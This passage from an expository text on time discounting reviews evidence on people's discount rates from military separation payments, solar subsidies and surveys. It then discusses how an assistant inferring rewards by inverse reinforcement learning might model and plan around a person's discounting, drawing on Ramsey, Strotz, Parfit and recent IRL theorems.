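A few government programmes have offered large sums over much longer periods. When the United States reduced its armed forces in the early 1990s, more than 65,000 people who agreed to leave could choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. John Warner and Saul Pleeter studied their choices in *The Personal Discount Rate* (2001).

The lump sum was six times the yearly payment, and the payments continued for twice as many years as the person had served. Someone with ten years' service could take six times the yearly payment at once or receive 20 yearly payments, starting immediately. At an interest rate of 5%, the 20 payments are worth about 13 yearly payments today, more than twice the lump sum. The two options are worth the same at a rate of about 19%. Just over half of the officers and about nine in ten of the enlisted personnel still took the lump sum.

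Warner and Pleeter estimated personal discount rates from 0% to over 30%, depending on factors such as age, education and the size of the payment. People were choosing between real payments worth tens of thousands of dollars, which makes this some of the strongest evidence for high discount rates. However, each person made only one choice, which showed only whether their rate was above or below the break-even rate. Break-even rates ranged only from about 17% to 20%, so estimates far outside that range depend heavily on the statistical model.

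People leaving the military also had other reasons to want the money at once. Many had to move house or find work, and some had high-interest debts. The yearly payments were fixed in dollars, so at 3% inflation a break-even rate of 17% was about 13.6% in real terms. Some people may have doubted that a future government would keep paying. The risk of death explains very little, because it was only a fraction of a percent a year for people in their thirties.

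De Groote and Verboven (2019) studied a similar trade-off in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*. Households in Flanders paid for solar panels up front and then received subsidies for the electricity the panels produced, for 20 years under the programme's original terms. Changes to the programme altered the future benefits of installing panels separately from the upfront price. Abbring and Daljord cite this case as part of the motivation for their analysis. The households behaved as if they discounted future benefits at about 15% a year, after inflation. At that rate, 20 equal yearly payments are worth 6.3 payments today, compared with 14.9 at a rate of 3%.

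De Groote and Verboven concluded that the government could have achieved the same adoption much more cheaply by paying households at the start. The reason households gave the later subsidies so little weight matters much more for inferring their values than for designing a subsidy. They might have been impatient, but they might also have expected to move house, lacked the cash for a large purchase, or feared that the government would change the rules.

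| Study | People | Money and delay | Estimated yearly rate | What else could look like impatience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler | Survey respondents | Imagined $15; one month to ten years | 345% at one month, 19% at ten years | Doubt about payment; tiny sums |
| Andersen and colleagues | 253 Danish adults | About $450; up to two years | 25%, or 10% after allowing for curvature | Terms for borrowing and saving |
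| Andreoni and Sprenger | 97 students | About $20; five to 14 weeks | About 30% | Terms for borrowing and saving |
| Warner and Pleeter | Over 65,000 people leaving the US military | Tens of thousands of dollars; often 20 years or more | 0% to over 30% | Debts, inflation, distrust |
| De Groote and Verboven | Households in Flanders | Solar panels; up to 20 years | About 15% | Lack of cash, moving house, distrust |

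### Why the estimates disagree

Frederick and colleagues reviewed decades of such studies and found estimates ranging from −6% a year to infinity, with no sign that they were converging. Differences in patience between people cannot be the main explanation for this range, because the same person often shows very different rates in different questions.

In another part of Thaler's study, people were indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. The implied annual rates are 139%, 34% and 29%. People also tend to discount losses less than gains. A single γ cannot describe all these choices if we treat the amounts as rewards.

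Measured discount rates also depend on the length of the delay. High rates over short delays, often taken as evidence for hyperbolic discounting, could also come from a fixed doubt about payment. Suppose someone who doesn't discount sees a 5% chance that a delayed payment will never come, however long the delay. They would want about 5% more money to wait, which is equivalent to 85% a year for a delay of one month, 5% a year for a delay of one year and 0.5% a year for a delay of a decade. When Frederick and colleagues left out studies with average delays of less than a year, they no longer found that longer delays went with lower rates.

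Smaller influences also add up. A person might have a true discount rate of 2%, expect 3% inflation, and see a 1% yearly risk of not being paid. If the value they place on money rises with the square root of the amount, they would want about $109.30 in a year instead of $100 now. A researcher who attributed the extra $9.30 entirely to time would report a discount rate of 9.3%, more than four times the true one.

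*Individual Discount Rates* (2022), by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, combined 927 estimates from 56 experimental studies. Researchers seem less likely to publish results that look odd, such as negative rates, which pushes the average up. After correcting for this, the average discount rate was 33% a year. The rate also depended on whether the participants were students and whether the experiment took place in a laboratory, so it would be a mistake to use 33% in an IRL algorithm as if it were a constant of human nature.

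### From money to health, children and causes

A γ measured with money may not apply to the other things a person values. A discount rate of 30% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.9993 a day. If Anna discounted her exam marks at that rate, an evening of study would be worth more to her than an evening out from about 1,270 days before the exam, but she starts studying only 17 days before it. Either she discounts evenings and marks far more steeply than people discount money, or her late start has some other explanation, such as a short planning horizon. Evidence about money therefore casts doubt on a steady γ of 0.95 a day, but it isn't enough to determine what should replace it.

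Direct comparisons of people's stated preferences with their behaviour also suggest caution. Frederick and colleagues describe work by the economist Victor Fuchs, who asked people whether they would prefer $1,500 now or $4,000 in five years. Their answers were not correlated with whether they smoked, wore seat belts, exercised or had credit card debt. These behaviours all depend on more than patience. A smoker may discount the future heavily, enjoy cigarettes more than other people do, or find it harder to stop.

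Nobody can save a healthy year for later or borrow one from the future, so interest rates don't complicate choices about health as they do choices about money. Matousek and colleagues found that people were on average less patient about health than about money. But choices about health also depend on how much people value it at different ages. Someone who values being able to run at 40 more than at 70 could give the same answers as an impatient person without discounting time at all.

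People may not count their own risk of death when they discount benefits to their children and grandchildren. Suppose a 70-year-old woman has a pure time preference factor of 0.97 a year and a 2% yearly risk of death. Her choices about money for herself would suggest a γ of about 0.95, which gives a benefit 30 years away a weight of 22%. If the money is for a grandchild, she has no reason to count her own risk of death, and the weight is 40%. An observer who applied the γ of 0.95 to both kinds of choice would underestimate her concern for the grandchild by almost half.

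Choices about causes that outlive a person are harder to observe, so researchers have mostly relied on surveys. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked roughly 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now or in the future. The median respondent considered saving one person today equivalent to saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply discount rates of 7.4% and 3.9% a year.

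These answers may reflect beliefs about the future more than indifference to the people in it. Someone might expect better medicine to save those lives anyway, or doubt that any programme could deliver the promised benefits a century from now. Shane Frederick asked the question in several other ways in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003) and found that the apparent discount rate varied greatly with the wording. In some versions, most people valued present and future lives equally.

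## Planning for someone with a discount that is not their own

An assistant that has inferred how steeply someone discounts the future must still decide whether to plan with that discount, and that depends on what the discount represents.

### One skipped workout

Suppose Dana has a free gym membership. A workout would take 16 units of effort this week and bring a benefit worth 30 next week, but she goes home instead. An observer who knows those numbers can infer that she gives next week's benefit a weight below 16/30, or about 0.53. Suppose the weight is one half, so a workout is worth −16 + 15 = −1 to her. She might weight the benefit this way for at least three reasons.

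Dana may care less about later benefits, with a steady γ of 0.5 a week. She may not discount at all but believe that the benefit has only a 50% chance of arriving, perhaps because her last exercise programme did nothing for her. Or she may have a self-control problem. With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in weeks, she values next week's workout at −8 + 10 = 2 and sincerely plans to go. When next week comes, the workout is worth −1 again and she goes home.

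| Reason for the weight of one half | Does she want to go next week? | What would help | Effect of a 2-unit penalty for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers benefits sooner | No, it is worth −0.5 | An easier workout | She goes, against her own preferences |
| She doubts the benefit will come | No, it is worth −1 | Evidence about her chances | She goes, which is a mistake if her doubts are right |
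| She lacks self-control | Yes, it is worth 2 | A penalty she agrees to in advance | She keeps to her plan |

If Dana has the second reason and the benefit really has a 90% chance of arriving, telling her so would make the workout worth 11 units to her. It would not help if she already expected the benefit. If a closer gym cut the effort from 16 units to 14, she would go whichever of the three reasons she had, so an assistant that cannot tell the reasons apart should look for this kind of help first.

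The penalty also tests whether Dana expects to be tempted, since she would agree to it a week ahead only if she did. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, called this precommitment and used it himself. He had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. But he thought that most people seldom precommit because they are unsure what they will want later, so an observer can't conclude that someone who refuses to precommit has no self-control problem.

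People's regrets are also evidence of what they value. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about their values. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), Shefrin and Thaler argued that earlier economists had discussed inconsistent plans without dealing directly with self-control.

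A fourth possibility, between doubt and weak self-control, is that Dana faces a constant risk of unknown size, which can also give her weights of 1/(1 + t). She then skips this week and plans to go next week, just as she would if she lacked self-control. But once a week has passed without the loss she feared, she has reason to think the risk is low. She now gives the following week's benefit a weight of 2/3, so the workout is worth 4 and she goes. An observer who watched her for only one week could not tell her from someone who would skip every time.

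### Should a preference for sooner count?

Doubts can be right or wrong, and people often want help with self-control. It is harder to say what an assistant should do about pure time preference, the wish to have good things sooner for its own sake.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, rejected such a preference, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to weakness of imagination. He was asking how much of its income a nation should save, assuming that the community lasts forever. In his illustration of the resulting rule, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. An assistant that planned for someone's distant future without any time preference might ask for similarly large sacrifices.

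Ramsey might not have objected to Dana's discounting. In an after-dinner talk in 1925, he said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this "at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, accepts the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while Ramsey's own paper was about the rate a society should use. If so, his criticism of discounting applies to governments, and an assistant can't simply use it to justify overruling an individual.

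Strotz was more tolerant of personal discounting. He wrote that anyone who finds it foolish to discount the future because it is remote must have been very strongly trained as a child. In his view, someone who discounts at a constant rate can behave quite prudently, "empty moralizing aside". Inconsistent plans worried him more. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which, each year, the oldest controls the family's income and then dies. Each brother weighs the others' interests differently, and none of them speaks for the whole family. Strotz concluded that it makes no sense to tell an economist to respect "the consumer's" wishes when those wishes change in this way.

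Strotz suggested trusting people's decisions about future dates as long as none of those dates is close. Suppose we ask Dana today about a workout two years from now. If she has hyperbolic weights, the benefit a week after that workout counts for 99% as much as the effort, unit for unit, so she chooses to exercise. If she has a steady γ of 0.5 a week, the benefit counts for only half as much, so she declines. The rule therefore corrects lapses of self-control but leaves a steady preference alone. However, it favours a hyperbolic discounter's distant plans over their present wishes, and Strotz offered it more as a practical suggestion than as a proof that those plans have more authority.

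Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, examined whether a steady bias towards the near is irrational. He noted that all plausible theories of a person's interests discount for uncertainty but not for remoteness alone. In a passage quoted in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, John Rawls likewise holds that rational choice can give a nearer advantage more weight because it is more certain, but not just because it comes first.

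According to Parfit, the best argument that it is irrational to care when a pain comes is that later pains hurt just as much. But he pointed out that a purely self-interested person can't use this argument, because they give less weight to other people's pains, which also hurt just as much. If it is rational to care who feels a pain, we need a further argument to show that it is irrational to care when it is felt.

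Parfit also imagined waking up in hospital, unsure whether he had had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or would have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours yesterday, and most would not call this irrational, although it means more pain in total. Parfit argued that we dread future pain even when we can't prevent it, so our inability to change the past doesn't explain why we care less about past pain. The example makes it harder to dismiss timing as irrelevant, although it doesn't prove that it is rational to prefer nearer rewards.

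Parfit's test case is an imaginary man called Proximus, who prefers nearer rewards, knows all the facts, thinks clearly and has no regrets. Hume, whom Parfit quotes, argued that choosing a lesser good over a greater one is not contrary to reason, but he also called his own bias towards the near a "natural infirmity" that he might regret. An assistant could therefore help Hume resist the bias and be acting on his wishes, but doing the same to Proximus would impose someone else's wishes on him.

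Another defence of discounting starts from personal identity. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, meaning the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and a person later. Connectedness comes in degrees, and if it fades over the decades, it is arguably reasonable to care less about the person one will be at 80. This might justify some discounting of a pension but hardly of a benefit a week away, because people change so little in a week.

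The argument also doesn't easily yield a consistent discount. Suppose half of someone's concern for their future depends on continuity, which lasts for life, and half on connectedness, which fades by 10% a year. Next year then has 0.95 times the weight of this year, but the 21st year from now has 0.99 times the weight of the 20th. Because this discounting is not exponential, the person's preferences can reverse as time passes, and someone could charge them a fee to change their plans and another to change them back.

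Most moral philosophers think governments should use a zero rate of pure time preference when comparing present and future generations. Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that this agreement may come from neglecting agent-relative reasons, which depend on a person's own relationship to those affected. The paper defends social discounting, so it doesn't show how Dana should weigh her own future.

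Sung's *Time Bias and Altruism* reports that people's biases about time typically disappear when they consider what they want for someone else. A good friend would therefore probably discount the future less when planning for Dana than Dana does herself. The friend's plan may be wise, but it is not evidence of what Dana values.

If a person is well informed, has no regrets and still prefers benefits sooner, an assistant should respect that preference, though it can tell them what waiting would bring.

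Observers can also miss a bias towards the near. In another of Parfit's examples, someone can have a painful treatment now or wait a year for new equipment that will make it half as painful. They discount next year's pain by half, so the later treatment should seem only a quarter as bad. They still choose the treatment now, to avoid a year of dread. An observer who left dread out of the reward function would infer that this person cares at least twice as much about next year's pain as about today's.

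### Using the reward with another discount

Suppose an assistant decides that Dana's discount is a mistake. It might then infer her rewards using her real discount function but plan for her with a different one. Skalse and Abate's paper on non-exponential discounting shows why this can fail.

Dana's numbers come from the gym example described earlier, in which Skalse and Abate also subtract 1 unit for joining. The plan is worth 1 at the start, but once the person has joined, carrying on is worth −1. A resolute agent joins and exercises, a naive one joins but goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins.

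With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way. With any other kind, a resolute agent's choice can depend on when it made its plan. In a second example from the paper, an agent chooses between 2 units now and 3 units one step later. If it has just made its plan, it takes the 2, because the 3 are worth only 1.5 after discounting. If it made its plan two steps ago, it waits for the 3, because at that point the 2 were worth 0.67 and the 3 were worth 0.75. An observer who didn't know when the plan began would see the same agent make opposite choices in the same situation.

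Suppose two people both have weights of 1/(1 + t). The first has the rewards from the gym example. The second gets a thrill from joining, but then finds membership a burden whether or not they exercise.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 19 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Reward for going home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
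| Value of the whole plan at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, once joined | −1 | −1 |
| Total for the whole plan without discounting | 13 | −7 |

The second person's thrill is 20 units larger, but their burden one step later is 40 units larger and is discounted by half, so the differences cancel. If both people are the same type, whether naive, sophisticated or resolute, they behave identically, even if they choose by softmax. But an assistant that planned without discounting would send the first person to the gym and tell the second to stay away. The assistant could not learn which person it was helping from any amount of data from this environment.

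The assistant could still help both of them with self-control. If they are naive, a 2-unit penalty for going home would make both carry out the plan they preferred at the start. The ambiguity causes trouble only when the assistant replaces their judgement of how much the future matters.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 9, described earlier, shows that such pairs are common when discount functions give the next step different weights. It requires only that episodes end within a fixed number of steps and that at least one state before the end is more likely after one action than another. If the assistant plans with an exponential discount, the two reward functions can also have different best policies, even if the observer knows the person's whole policy and exactly how they discount.

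If two discount functions agree about the next step but differ later, Theorem 8 guarantees only that the problem arises in some environment. For instance, 1/(1 + t) and a γ of 0.5 both give the next step a weight of 1/2, but the step after that gets 1/3 under the first and 1/4 under the second. In the proof, one action ends the episode immediately and the other leads down a path with no further choices. Suppose we add 10 units to ending now and 30 units to a state two steps down the path. At a weight of 1/3 the additions cancel, but at 1/4 the later one is worth only 7.5, which shifts the comparison toward ending now.

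### What extra knowledge can do

The requirement that episodes end is partly technical. With weights of 1/(1 + t), a reward of 1 per step adds up to an infinite total if it never stops, so the theory can't be used to compare endless lives in the usual way. Skalse and Abate extend some of their results to episodes that are certain to end but have no fixed maximum length, which is closer to a human life.

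The theorems also allow any reward function and show only that a troublesome counterpart exists. An algorithm might never choose the second person's rewards, and we might have good reason to think them unlikely. In the gym example, a little outside knowledge is enough to exclude them. Suppose we know that the person is naive, that joining is worth −1 and that going home is worth 0. We also know the noise level, so we can infer the gaps in value from how often they choose each action. If e is the reward for exercising and b the later benefit, then

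e/2 + b/3 = 2 before joining, and e + b/2 = −1 after joining

The only solution is e = −16 and b = 30. We now know both rewards and can plan with any discount we like.

This works because the person's preferences are inconsistent. Someone who discounts exponentially weighs exercise against its benefit in the same proportion at both points, so the two choices give us the same equation twice. The naive person weighs them in a different proportion at each point, so the second choice gives us new information.

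Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many kinds of bias can make a person's behaviour more informative about their reward function than perfectly rational behaviour would be. They simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality, including short horizons, steep discounting, hyperbolic discounting and random noise. In 20 random decision problems, an observer who knew the exact bias tried to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. After 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight departures were more informative than perfect rationality, at least at some strength. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

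A driving simulation with four possible reward functions shows why. The functions differed in how much the driver cared about things such as speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function, so an observer trying to infer it did hardly better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged in most cases, but they swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. On average, watching these drivers was about as informative as narrowing the four candidates to two.

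The observer has to know about the bias to benefit from it. When Chan and colleagues made the observer treat biased people as rational apart from noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour entirely. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed only noise. Even mistaking a short horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, did less harm than treating short-sightedness as noise.

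These results don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the observer had a short list of candidate rewards, which left little room for counterparts like the second gym member. All the people were simulated. Short-sightedness makes only some rewards easier to infer. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond that range. We can't infer from this choice how much they would value the larger reward, and the same is true of many of a person's long-term goals.

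### Measuring the discount function first

Conversely, we can infer the discount function from choices whose rewards we already know. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* uses the moments when someone switches from one action to another, because both actions must be worth the same to them at that point. The algorithm searches for a discount function that makes the two values as close as possible at every recorded switch.

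The paper tests this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent receives a steady income, which it can spend for an immediate reward or invest to earn interest later. The agent faces a constant risk that everything will end, but doesn't know how large the risk is. It spends at first and starts to invest once it has survived long enough to believe the risk is low. In the other task, it first moves to a small reward nearby and later sets out for a larger one further away. The researchers added random errors to the recorded switching times. In both tasks, the best-fitting discount functions were close to the true one.

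They had no human data, and the method only works if the reward function and the workings of the environment are known. It would therefore suit a laboratory experiment with known payoffs better than a record of someone's life. We could measure a person's discount function in such an experiment and then use it to infer their rewards elsewhere, but only if they discount both kinds of reward in the same way. The studies of money and health give us reason to doubt that they do. We also can't tell from the switching times why someone discounts. In the investment task, the agent waits to invest because it is learning about a risk, and an assistant that treated this as weak self-control would push it to invest too early.
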